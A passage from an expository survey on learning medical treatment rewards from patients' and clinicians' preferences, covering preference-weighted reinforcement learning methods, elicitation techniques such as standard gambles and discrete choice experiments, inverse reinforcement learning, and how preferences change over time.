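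The weights are much less convincing. In the side-effect analysis, letting doctors' success rate vary between patients, with no other change, lowered the weight on depression from 0.60 to 0.10. When the weights could vary with patients' characteristics, there was strong statistical evidence that preferences differ (p < 0.001). But in the mania analysis, none of the characteristics had an effect larger than twice its standard error, so it's unclear from the data which patients care more about which outcome.

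Luckett and colleagues prove that the data can identify the weights if doctors always do better than a coin toss. But they estimated the doctors' success rate, ρ, at 43% to 45% in the mania analysis and 46% to 49% in the other. In the simplest version, a rule that doctors follow 43% of the time explains their choices better than one they follow 52% of the time, because 43% is further from 50%. The program can therefore return weights that doctors mostly acted against. The data may still identify the weights, since doing better than a coin toss is sufficient but not necessary. However, weights that contradict most prescriptions are hard to interpret as what the doctors were aiming for.

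Prescriptions also depend on things other than preferences. Race and insurance helped predict which patients received antidepressants, and Luckett and colleagues included both in their models. If an uninsured patient goes without a drug because of its price, the method may underestimate how much she cared about her depression. None of the methods in this line of work models open conflict between patients and clinicians. In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) make this point about the questionnaire methods.

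### A new questionnaire at every stage

*Using Patient Preferences to Estimate Optimal Treatment Strategies for Competing Outcomes* (Butler, 2016) proposed that estimates over several stages should reflect how satisfied patients are with earlier results and how their preferences change. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (Zhong and Wang, 2026) models each patient as having a new hidden preference at every stage and uses a new questionnaire to estimate it. Questions can have more than two possible answers, and each stage can have more than two treatments.

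APP-RL works backward from the last stage:

1. Estimate each patient's preference from that stage's questionnaire, and use it to combine her efficacy and side effects into one reward.
2. Fit two models, one that predicts this reward from the patient's characteristics and treatment, and one that predicts which treatment she would receive. The combined estimate of a treatment's average reward is accurate in large samples if either model is correct.
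3. Grow a decision tree. For every possible split, such as age above 60, and every pair of treatments, estimate the average reward if all the patients on one side received one treatment and the rest received the other. Keep the best split and repeat within each group, until the groups are too small, the gain is negligible or the tree reaches its maximum depth.
4. Move to the stage before, and credit each patient with what she would probably have earned with the best later treatment.

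For step 4, suppose a patient earned 4 points in the first stage and 3 in the second. The model predicts 3.5 points for the second treatment she received and 5 for the best one. Her total for the first decision is 4 + 3 + (5 − 3.5) = 8.5. Starting from her actual results and adding only the predicted loss keeps the model's errors from building up across stages.

Zhong and Wang tested APP-RL on simulated patients with ten-question surveys. The table gives the average share of patients for whom the program chose correctly, which in two-stage simulations meant at both stages. Preferences were uniformly distributed in the one-stage simulations, and every wrong treatment at a given stage carried the same loss in the two-stage simulations.

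| Simulation | 300 patients | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, two treatments: APP-RL | 87.1% | 92.7% | 96.6% | – |
| The same: Butler's Q-learning | 70.6% | 73.8% | 77.3% | – |
| One decision, three treatments: APP-RL | 85.3% | 92.7% | 97.5% | – |
| Two decisions, three treatments each, tree-shaped rule: APP-RL | – | – | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| The same, with a rule that is not tree-shaped | – | – | 81.6% | 82.3% |

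Choosing treatments at random would be right at both stages for about 11% of patients, so even the last row is a good result. Only the first simulation includes a competing method, because Butler's method can't handle three treatments or several stages. LUQ-Learning can handle both, but Zhong and Wang did not test it.

### How much the simulations show

The comparison with Butler's method gave APP-RL an advantage. The correct rule was to treat when one characteristic was above −0.25 and another was at most 0.5. A small decision tree can reproduce that rule exactly, but the linear regressions in Butler's method cannot. Giving every patient whichever treatment was right for more of them would have been correct for about 59%, and with 300 patients Butler's method improved on that by only 12 percentage points. Zhong and Wang did not compare the methods on a rule that suits linear regression.

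In the two-stage simulation, a tree was poorly suited to the correct treatment rule, which depended partly on the sum of two characteristics. A tree splits on one characteristic at a time, so it can only approximate that rule in steps. Accuracy fell by about ten points with 1,000 patients, and doubling the number of patients recovered less than one point.

A more serious limitation is that preferences had no influence on the correct treatment in the head-to-head comparison. The correct treatment depended only on two characteristics and was worth exactly one point more to every patient, whatever her weights. APP-RL's trees also split on patients' characteristics and not on their answers, so two patients with the same characteristics would get the same drug even if, like the two invented patients above, they wanted different things. At the second stage, the tree could use the patient's estimated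 utility from the first, so her earlier answers mattered indirectly. Zhong and Wang's framework would allow splits on the answers themselves, but their simulations don't show how well this would work. The simulations also lack a simple control that uses the same trees with equal weights for everyone.

Individual weights would be less reliable than the accuracy figures suggest. With the ten questions in the first simulation, the estimate for a patient whose true preference is h = 0 has a standard error of about 0.54. Weights from 0.30 to 0.70 are within one standard error of the truth, and this range includes 0.625, where the choice between drugs A and B changes in the earlier example. Two of the ten questions provide about two thirds of the information, so better questions could help more than additional ones.

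Like Butler's method, APP-RL assumes that among patients with the same characteristics and questionnaire answers, preferences are unrelated to which treatment they receive and to how they would respond to each one. This lets the program estimate preferences and outcomes separately. The assumption can fail if, for example, a bus driver tells her doctor that she can't risk drowsiness and gets a different drug for that reason, but the questionnaire doesn't cover drowsiness. Randomizing the treatment solves this problem, but it doesn't help if patients who dread side effects stop taking their pills, because then their preferences affect the outcome.

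Zhong and Wang's own simulation violates the assumption. To keep the right treatment's weighted advantage fixed at 1 point, they made its effects depend on the hidden preference. For some patients, the right treatment improves efficacy by 3 points. It worsens side effects by 1 point if such a patient weighs the outcomes equally, but by 7 if she puts a weight of 0.8 on efficacy. APP-RL combines the two outcomes for each patient before modeling them, so these differences largely cancel out when the estimated weight is close to the true one. Butler's method models the outcomes separately, so it has to account for the differences in both. The result suggests that APP-RL can tolerate this particular violation, but the violation may also explain part of its lead.

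APP-RL gives patients a new questionnaire at each stage and assumes that the latest answers override all earlier ones, so it discards useful answers if a patient's preferences haven't changed. LUQ-Learning assumes that a patient keeps the same weights throughout and uses later answers to refine its estimate of them. If the patient's preferences do change, that estimate will mix old preferences with new ones.

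Weights that change during treatment also complicate the reward. In the two-stage simulation, patients' second-stage preferences depended on how well the first stage had gone. Suppose the second stage scores 8 on efficacy and 2 on side effects whichever drug the patient took first. With a weight of 0.3 on efficacy and 0.7 on side effects, it is worth 3.8 points. With those weights swapped, it is worth 6.2. A first drug that shifts the patient's efficacy weight from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore adds 2.4 points to the reward without improving either outcome, and under APP-RL those points would count in favor of prescribing it.

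## Whether comparisons are better evidence than scores, and whose to use

A reward learned from people's answers can be no better than those answers. The usual argument for comparisons is that people find them easier than scores and answer them more consistently. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), raters who give scores need careful training to use the same scale, and even then the scale can vary from person to person and from day to day.

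Scoring two outcomes also ranks them, so one could argue that scores are at least as good as comparisons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this in seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers estimated a number for each item, and the rest saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors.

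| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
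| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing led to fewer errors than scoring in all seven tasks, so people evidently don't compare two things by scoring each one first. But the last two tasks have no correct answer, so their percentages measure how often workers disagreed. These tasks are the most like judging a medical outcome, and comparing reduced disagreement by only 5 and 2 percentage points. The time savings are also less impressive than they look, because workers who saw pairs probably had fewer answers to give.

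A comparison also carries less information than a score. Shah and colleagues calculated when lower noise makes up for this. Suppose people give n answers about d items, the noise in a score has standard deviation σₛ, and the noise in a comparison has standard deviation σ꜀. The smallest squared error per item that any method can guarantee is

Scoring: dσₛ²/n

Comparing: between 0.0008κ · dσ꜀²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ꜀²/n

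where κ depends on how far apart the items can be relative to the noise, and is never more than 1/4. The factor 5/κ² is therefore at least 80, so the formula guarantees that comparing is better only if scores are about nine times as noisy as comparisons. It guarantees that scoring is better only if comparisons are about 70 times as noisy as scores. Most real cases probably fall in between. As *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out, collecting more answers doesn't change which method is better, because both errors shrink at the same rate.

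Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise by running a pilot study on questions with known answers. Nobody knows the correct value of a year on dialysis, so health researchers usually ask the same people the same questions again and check whether their answers agree.

### How health researchers ask

The simplest method is a rating scale, often a line from 0 (the worst imaginable health) to 100 (the best). Most alternatives are forms of comparison.

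In a standard gamble, a patient chooses between a certain outcome, such as survival on dialysis, and a treatment that brings full recovery with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer changes p until the patient finds the two options equally good. If p is then 0.7, dialysis has a value of 0.7 on a scale from death (0) to recovery (1). Because one option involves risk, these comparisons measure how much better one outcome is than another, which a simple ranking does not. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so seven consistent answers can find the value to within one point out of 100. However, a patient who dislikes gambling will insist on a higher p, which makes dialysis look better than she thinks it is.

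The time trade-off measures preferences in years of life instead of risk. If a patient finds ten years on dialysis as good as six years in full health, dialysis has a value of 0.6. A patient who cares little about the distant future gives up later years easily, which makes dialysis look worse.

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between descriptions that differ in several ways, and a model similar to Bradley-Terry estimates a weight for each feature. If an extra month of survival has a weight of 0.1 and severe nausea has a weight of −0.3, the average respondent would give up three months of survival to avoid the nausea.

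In best-worst scaling, people pick the best and the worst of three or more items (Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues, 2016, *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*). With five items, these two picks show which item is preferred in seven of the ten possible pairs.

### Asking the same people again

The retest studies disagree about which method is most consistent. *Reconsidering the use of rankings in the valuation of health states* had about 200 people in the United Kingdom repeat a ranking and a time trade-off after about ten weeks. *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons* (Bijlenga, Birnie and colleagues, 2011) retested three methods after 3 to 16 days, using descriptions of complicated pregnancies. *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* retested 21 people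 in Lebanon after three to four weeks, and *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents* covers younger respondents. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026) had about 100 people repeat each of two tasks within minutes, using ten life values such as security and benevolence instead of health states.

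| Respondents | Measure of agreement | Results |
|---|---|---|
| UK adults | Intraclass correlation (median) | Ranking 0.93, time trade-off 0.79 |
| Dutch patients, professionals and laypeople | Intraclass correlation | Rating scale 0.69, time trade-off 0.46 |
| The same | Kappa | Discrete choice 0.25 |
| Lebanese adults | Intraclass correlation | Standard gamble 0.67 |
| Adolescents | Kendall's tau | Rating scale 0.20–0.40, time trade-off 0.22–0.38, standard gamble 0.25–0.37 |
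| Online participants | Kendall's tau | Best-worst scaling 0.69, ranking 0.47 |

All these measures equal 1 for perfect agreement, but they aren't comparable with one another. The UK study is the best evidence for rankings, because the same people gave both rankings and time trade-off values. When the researchers kept only the order of the time trade-off values, agreement rose to 0.84, still below the 0.93 for direct rankings.

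In the Dutch study, by contrast, respondents rated the discrete choices as easy and the time trade-off as difficult, yet their choices were the least stable. If both options in a pair are equally popular, a kappa of 0.25 means that people gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time. Bijlenga and colleagues suspect that their retest pairs were too complex, since simpler pairs had given very good results in an earlier study. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts some instability. Someone who prefers one option 73% of the time will give the same answer twice only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Low agreement on close pairs therefore doesn't make the answers useless, but one answer per pair isn't enough.

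Rankings are also less stable in the middle. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, 54% of people changed their first choice within minutes, while 81% changed the value they had ranked sixth. Best-worst scaling was more stable, but it took 8.6 minutes instead of 4.6 and collected 22 picks, so part of its advantage probably comes from asking more questions. Rankings of extreme outcomes aren't always stable either. Six of the 21 people in Lebanon reversed the order of the two worst health states.

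These results give more support to the claim that comparisons are easier than to the claim that they are more reliable. The answer also depends on the method. In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, 307 patients with lung cancer completed both a discrete choice experiment and a swing weighting exercise, in which patients judge how much it matters to move each feature of a treatment from its worst level to its best. Survival came first with both methods, but the overall rankings differed, and the weights were further apart in the discrete choice experiment. The study converted the swing answers into weights with a fixed formula based on rank. With three features, that formula always gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, even for a patient who cares almost only about survival.

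### What a comparison loses

Besides leaving out how much better one outcome is, a comparison can give a result that depends on which options are compared. Suppose a patient judges drugs on survival, side effects and convenience, and always picks the one that is better on more of the three. Drug A ranks first for survival, second for side effects and third for convenience. Drug B ranks third, first and second, and drug C ranks second, third and first. The patient then prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. A doctor who shows her only A and B will conclude that she wants B, while one who shows her only B and C will conclude that she wants C.

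Many noisy comparisons can partly show how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, because people reverse the order of two outcomes more often when the outcomes are close in value. In the UK survey, values calculated from rankings alone had an intraclass correlation of 0.97 with the average time trade-off values. *Keep it simple* (Craig, van Busschbach and Salomon, 2009) found correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 between the two methods in several countries, although rankings made mild health problems look worse than the time trade-off did. Rankings also don't provide the scale's end points, so researchers have to set them separately, for example by giving the worst state its time trade-off value.

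This works only if the reversals come from uncertainty about similar outcomes. When half of the patients strongly prefer one treatment and half strongly prefer the other, the 50:50 split looks the same as if everyone were indifferent. The UK result is therefore evidence about a population's average values, not about any one patient's. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* (Flynn, Louviere and colleagues, 2008) describes a related problem with death. Suppose 70% of people would choose life in any state of health, and 30% would prefer death to a particular state. The model treats this as a modest preference for life that everyone shares, with log-odds of 0.85. But the first group always chooses life, so its answers can't show how far any state is from death, and the model puts death in the wrong place on the scale.

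*Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* reports other statistical objections to turning ranks into values and suggests limiting the number of states people rank at once.

### Inferring the reward without asking

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids questions altogether by looking for a reward that would make people's recorded behavior close to optimal. In the earlier two-stage example, the woman with pneumonia had an 80% chance of survival if treatment began with fluid and an 86% chance if it began with a vasopressor. Suppose her doctors nevertheless started with fluid. If they were acting optimally, something other than survival must have counted, such as a penalty c for using the vasopressor. Fluid is the better choice when

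0.80 > 0.86 − c

so any penalty above 0.06 explains the decision. A penalty of 0.07 and a penalty of 0.5 fit equally well, but they would lead to very different treatment for patients who need the drug more. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every treatment optimal.

Most current methods assume only that good choices are more likely than bad ones. If doctors choose fluid 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives α(c − 0.06) = 1, where α is the doctors' consistency and c is the penalty. So c is 0.16 if α is 10 and 0.08 if α is 50, and these choices alone aren't enough to tell which is right.

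The doctors may also have no such penalty in mind. They may be following an old protocol or underestimating the drug. The program would then treat a habit or an error as something the doctors value, and the policy it learns would repeat the mistake.

Patients' own behavior seems a more direct guide to what they want. Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye (2024), in *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied 1,026 courses of care at an immunology clinic in Brisbane. The states were an upcoming in-person appointment, an upcoming video appointment, discharge, admission to the hospital, and removal from the clinic's list. The actions were to attend or to miss the appointment. They assumed that a course of care with total reward R becomes more likely in proportion to exp(R), and found these weights:

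| State | Weight |
|---|---|
| In-person appointment | −0.76 |
| Video appointment | −0.71 |
| Discharge | 0.95 |
| Admission to the hospital | −0.63 |
| Removal from the list | −0.98 |

One in-person appointment followed by discharge has a reward of 0.19, and one video appointment followed by discharge has a reward of 0.24. This difference makes the video course about 5% more likely, after accounting for how often the clinic offers each kind of appointment. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that patients generally prefer telehealth, but that patients who need an interpreter and those under 30 prefer to come in person.

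But in this model the clinic chooses between video and in-person appointments, and patients decide only whether to attend. The method adjusts the weights until the model's average number of video appointments matches the records. It also relies on experts' estimates of how the clinic works, such as that 95% of patients start with an in-person appointment. If the clinic booked more video appointments than the experts thought, the weight on video would rise even if patients disliked video appointments.

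The model's own predictions give little support for preferring video. Patients were slightly more likely to miss a video appointment than an in-person one (a ratio of 1.02), which contradicts an earlier analysis of the same data. The strongest preference for video came from eight private patients.

### When patients and clinicians disagree

Asking people directly raises the question of whom to ask. Templin and colleagues cite a choice experiment on cholesterol-lowering drugs in which patients and providers considered six features. After the risk of liver damage, patients cared most about how and how often they would take the drug, the two features that providers ranked last.

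In the Dutch pregnancy study, 24 patients, 30 professionals and 27 laypeople largely ranked the features in the same order of importance but valued them differently. Rankings can therefore hide a disagreement that matters when a treatment involves risk. The method also affected which groups seemed to disagree. The table shows the weight each group gave to a planned cesarean compared with a spontaneous vaginal birth.

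| Method | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | −0.045 | −0.005 |
| Discrete choice | 0.093 | −0.131 |

Patients minded the cesarean more than professionals did on the rating scale, but professionals minded it more in the discrete choice task. The discrete choice weights were not statistically significant, so the reversal may be due to chance. Still, Bijlenga and colleagues found that the method of asking generally affected the results more than whether the respondents were patients or professionals. Researchers who question patients and clinicians in different ways could therefore easily find a disagreement that isn't there. These pregnancy results may not carry over to cancer.

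They cite a recommendation to use laypeople's values for decisions about public spending and patients' values for treatment guidelines and individual care. By that standard, a reward for treating patients should not rest on clinicians' values alone, even where clinicians agree closely with each other or with a language model, as they did on the discharge summaries. Clinicians usually know more about what a treatment is likely to do, but they can't infer from that how much a patient minds the result.

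### Combining two groups' labels

PiPrO, the method that Templin and colleagues published in 2026, learns from both groups at once. They tested it on 10,000 simulated cases with one yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient takes her medication as prescribed. The language model Llama 3.1 turned two descriptions of each case, one from the community's point of view and one from the physician's, into lists of numbers. A small neural network then gives each description a score, and PiPrO combines the two:

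Combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

Here α is the weight on the community score. If the community score is 1.2 and the physician score is −0.4, an α of 0.75 gives a combined score of 0.8, which the usual logistic formula converts to a 69% chance that the patient takes her medication. An α of 0.25 gives a combined score of 0, or a 50% chance.

The simulated community labels every case but sometimes gives the wrong answer at random. The simulated physicians label only some cases and lean toward saying the patient will take her medication. The program trains only the network for the first 100 rounds. After that, it also tests different values of α and favors those that increase agreement with the two groups' labels, with a mild penalty for values far from 0.5.

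The mean squared error of the predictions fell from about 0.16 to 0.02. α shifted toward the physicians when community labels became noisier, and toward the community when physicians became more biased. When both noise and bias increased, it stayed near 0.5. In all four conditions tested, predictions of the true outcome were most accurate with α between about 0.4 and 0.6, but the learned α often went close to 0 or 1. It approached 1 even in a run with no community noise and no physician bias.

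The reward probably explains this, because α weights the agreement with each group. If the predictions match 95% of community labels and 85% of physician labels, the reward is 0.95α + 0.85(1 − α), which is highest at α = 1. The program can raise its reward without improving its predictions, by giving more weight to the group whose labels it already matches more often.

PiPrO also doesn't yet deal with conflicting values. When patients and providers disagree about whether a patient takes her medication, at least one group is wrong. But when they disagree about how often to take a drug, both can be right about the facts, and there is no true outcome against which to measure either group's bias. Templin and colleagues want the method to show which kinds of cases follow which group's priorities, but a single α for all cases can't do that. They acknowledge that real feedback may differ from their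 simulation.

### A treatment that neither group ranks first

Averaging is the simplest way to combine values. Suppose patients give survival a weight of 0.2 and freedom from side effects a weight of 0.8, and clinicians do the reverse. The average weight on each is 0.5.

| Treatment | Survival | Freedom from side effects | Value to patients | Value to clinicians | Value at average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
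| A | 9 | 2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| C | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Patients rank B first and clinicians rank A first, but the average selects C. This is a defensible compromise, since each group loses 1.1 points compared with its favorite, while under A or B the other group would lose 4.2. Averaging also never selects a treatment if both groups prefer the same alternative to it. But a patient who shares her group's weights would still be better off with B, and if the decision is only about her own treatment, it is hard to see why clinicians' weights should count.

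Pooling the comparisons wouldn't reveal that C is the compromise. Patients rank the treatments B, C, A and clinicians rank them A, C, B, so if the groups are the same size and everyone answers consistently, every pair splits 50:50. The Bradley-Terry model then gives all three treatments the same return, because the answers don't show that each group likes C almost as much as its favorite. If 60% of the respondents are clinicians, A comes first because it wins 60% of its comparisons with both B and C, and if 60% are patients, B comes first for the same reason.

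## How patients' and clinicians' preferences change over time

Most of the methods described so far measure a preference once and then rely on it. Yu and colleagues criticized this in their 2019 survey, which found very few clinical studies that learned from preferences or kept several goals separate. They wrote that all of these studies, in cancer, schizophrenia and laboratory testing, used only "static preferences or fixed objectives." In their view, a reward in medicine should change with time, the clinical situation and the patient's physical and mental condition.

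The criticism was slightly too broad, because Lizotte and Laber's lists of undominated drugs let a patient choose by different priorities at each visit. But the lists don't model how her priorities change, and most of the newer methods still treat priorities as fixed. LUQ-Learning assumes that a patient keeps the same weights throughout a trial, and the sepsis reward that Tan and colleagues learned from discharge summaries has no input for what a patient wants. A preference-conditioned policy accepts new weights at any time, but someone has to notice that they have changed. APP-RL uses a new questionnaire at every stage, but Zhong and Wang have tested it only on simulated patients. Their example is a college student with epilepsy who might accept a higher risk of seizures, and give up driving, to keep a clear head for his studies. After moving to the suburbs, he might accept less clear thinking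 to have fewer seizures and be able to drive.

### When a change of weight matters

Suppose an intense treatment scores 10 on efficacy and 2 on tolerability, and a mild one scores 6 and 7. If efficacy has weight w and tolerability has weight 1 − w, their values are

Intense: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

Mild: 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w

The two are equal at w = 5/9, or about 0.56.

| Weight on efficacy | Intense | Mild |
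|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 6.7 |

A program with the preference weight fixed at 0.8 recommends the intense treatment at every stage. Once the patient's preference weight falls to 0.3, she loses 2.3 points per stage by her own standards. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 would not have changed which treatment was best for her. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 would change it, but she would lose only half a point if the program missed it. The changes that matter most are therefore large ones that cross the threshold where the best treatment switches.

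Preference drift can refer to five things: adaptation to an illness, goals that shift with the prognosis, the effects of momentary states such as pain, changes in medical practice, and apparent changes caused by how researchers ask their questions. A program should respond differently to each. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Illness and prognosis

Adaptation means that a patient comes to value life with an illness more than she expected to. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* reviews studies of people with several chronic conditions. Most patients were willing to receive resuscitation or mechanical ventilation, or to continue dialysis, in their present health. Fewer were willing in imagined situations such as terminal illness or dependence on others. This difference is consistent with adaptation, but the imagined situations were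 often worse than the real ones, so a patient could give both answers without changing her preferences.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies with 5,711 patients. Each study asked patients at least twice about their goals, life-sustaining treatment or where they wanted to die. In 10 of the studies, more than half of the patients changed an answer.

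That figure overstates how much people's wishes change. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if an answer changed even once, and they used the highest figure when a study reported several. Suppose patients' wishes never change, but they give the opposite answer 10% of the time because they are tired or misread the question. Over two interviews, 18% would be counted as unstable, and over seven, the most in any of the studies, 52% would. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients counted as unstable rose by about 7 percentage points with each extra interview. Murali and colleagues conclude that infrequent interviews miss real changes, but random errors would produce the same pattern.

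Changes in preference are more convincing when they coincide with something else in a patient's life. In one study, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to shift their goal toward quality of life. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift toward aggressive care. Goals don't always move from cure to comfort as an illness advances, so a reward that changed this way automatically would be wrong for some patients. Patients who misunderstand their prognosis may need better information more than a different reward.

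Eleven of the 25 studies covered advanced cancer. Two others, with mixed groups of patients, found that those with cancer changed their answers more often than the rest. One found more changes late in the disease than early, but did not test the difference. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed their answers was 17 percentage points higher where most patients had cancer, but the 95% interval runs from −6 to 40. Murali and colleagues suggest that cancer patients alternate between hope during treatment and a lack of purpose afterward. However, the review doesn't compare the same patients' answers before and during treatment, which would be the most useful comparison for designing a chemotherapy reward.

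There is also good evidence that preferences can be stable. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks, starting with 82 and ending with 64. At least 80% gave stable ratings to the importance of comfort, independence, quality of life, support for those close to them and staying out of the hospital. Only 61% did so for extending life. The patients who left the study may have been the sickest, so these figures could overstate stability. Even so, ratings were least stable for extending life, the goal that most intensive care rewards take as their starting point.

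The group average hid much of this instability. The share of patients who rated extending life as important went from 43% to 32% and then to 39%, so a designer who compared only the first and last figures would see little change. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* reports that most research of this kind covers white older adults living at home in North America or Europe, so these results may not apply to other groups.

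### Pain and other momentary states

Childbirth provides the best-known example of a preference that changes and then changes back. Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked women about anesthesia before, during and after labor. About a month before the birth and in early labor, they generally preferred to avoid it. During active labor, their preference shifted toward avoiding pain, but a month after the birth it had shifted back toward avoiding anesthesia.

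The title refers to how people discount the future. One formula that can produce such a reversal is

Value now = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the value of an outcome when it happens, D is the delay in days and k sets how steeply the value falls. Suppose pain relief is worth 6, avoiding anesthesia is worth 10 but brings its benefit a day later, and k is 1. Thirty days ahead, relief is worth 6/31 = 0.19 and avoiding anesthesia 10/32 = 0.31. When the pain arrives, relief is worth 6 and avoiding anesthesia only 10/2 = 5.

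A standard discount factor γ in reinforcement learning can't reproduce a woman's change from wanting to avoid anesthesia a month before labor to wanting relief during labor. It shrinks the values of both options by the same proportion for each day of delay, so whichever is worth more during labor is also worth more a month before. With γ = 0.5 per day, relief is always worth more, which matches her preference only during labor, and with γ = 0.9, avoiding anesthesia is always worth more, which matches only her earlier preference.

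Earlier wishes may still have predictive value despite this reversal, but the evidence is mixed. *Exploring Women's Preferences for Labor Epidural Analgesia* found that preferences during pregnancy did not predict who had an epidural, but notes that earlier research found they did. What women receive also depends on the hospital and on how the birth goes. The timing of a survey also affects which preferences it measures. *Women's Preferences for Aspects of Labor Management* used a questionnaire sent to 1,251 women in Scotland who had recently had their first child. Weights from such a survey reflect what women want after the birth, which in the 1984 study differed from what they wanted during it.

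Patients' preferences can also change with states other than pain. Murali and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked terminally ill patients every 12 hours about their will to live, and the answers fluctuated with the patients' health and emotions. A yearly questionnaire would record only one of these answers, more or less at random.

### Changes in medical practice

Rewards inferred from doctors' decisions have a similar problem, because the records often cover years in which practice changed. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, studied this in American liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. Each time a liver became available, doctors chose one patient from the waiting list. The model describes each patient by eight features and gives patient a a probability proportional to

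exp(α ρₜ · xₐ)

where xₐ lists the features, ρₜ the weights at decision t, and α how consistently doctors follow them. This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options. One version of the method assumes that the average weights move by a small random step between decisions, so decisions close together in time help estimate each other's weights.

The estimates match the history of the allocation rules, although the program was not given that history. INR, a measure of blood clotting, was the least important feature in 2000. It gained importance after 2002, when the United States introduced MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease that relies heavily on INR and on creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Both lost importance toward the end of the decade, as more patients received priority for conditions the score doesn't measure. They gained it again from 2015, when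 a cap limited those exceptions. Bilirubin, also part of the score, did not become more important until 2008.

A simulation with known weights shows how well such changes can be recovered from choices. The table gives the average error in the estimated weights for four types of simulated doctor.

| Simulated doctor | One fixed set of weights | Separate weights for five periods | Gradually changing weights |
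|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0.252 | 0.294 | 0.201 |
| Changes suddenly | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.150 |
| Changes gradually | 0.165 | 0.289 | 0.134 |
| Improves, then partly regresses | 0.154 | 0.292 | 0.140 |

Splitting the records into separate periods was worse than ignoring change, probably because each period had too few decisions. Letting the weights change gradually helped most when the doctor's preferences changed suddenly, although the method is designed for small changes. The first row is weak evidence because the error for fixed weights varied widely between runs.

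The meaning of the changing weights is less clear. Hüyük and colleagues describe doctors as learning about a fixed reward, so in their account a new weight reflects a new belief about what helps patients. But doctors who follow a new allocation rule would make the same choices whether or not they believe in it. The method can therefore identify when practice changed, but the transplant records don't show whether doctors' values changed.

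### Changes that come from the question

People's answers can change even when their preferences do not. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), laypeople decided which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of them appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, answers differed from a person's usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often for pairs with more conflicting considerations.

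Keswani and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in people's choices is more than random noise, because people were less consistent when they found a pair difficult or considered more features. But the Bradley-Terry model also predicts more reversals between close options, even if preferences never change. Better evidence of change comes from fitting a separate model to each of a person's sessions. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

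Repeating a question within a session helps distinguish noise from change over time. If someone reverses 15% of her answers both within a session and between sessions a week apart, noise can explain both rates. If she reverses 5% within a session and 20% between sessions, something has probably changed. The range of 6% to 20% combines both kinds of repetition, so it can't be used to separate noise from change.

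Even a steady trend can be hard to interpret. The 147 people whose answers and models were most stable relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and taken shortcuts. A program should follow the first change and ignore the second, but both produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend also collecting people's reasons.

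Judges can also switch between standards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers several models of how people compare trajectories. In one, they add up the rewards, and in another, they consider regret, or how far the decisions fell short of the best available. Suppose one patient arrives in septic shock, receives excellent care and survives on dialysis, while another arrives with mild sepsis, receives mediocre care and goes home well. A clinician who judges the result prefers the second trajectory, and one who judges the decisions prefers the first. A clinician who is asked "Which patient did better?" one year and "Which patient received better care?" the next may therefore reverse her answer without changing her values.

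### Asking again and discounting old answers

The simplest way to detect a change is to ask again, as APP-RL does at every stage, but each new questionnaire adds error. For example, Zhong and Wang's ten questions had a standard error of about 0.54 for a patient with a hidden preference of 0, or equal weights. The intense treatment is chosen over the mild one only when the estimated preference is above 0.14. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this patient would therefore be wrongly assigned the intense treatment about 40% of the time. Two questionnaires in a row would lead to different treatments 48% of the time, even if her preference never changed.

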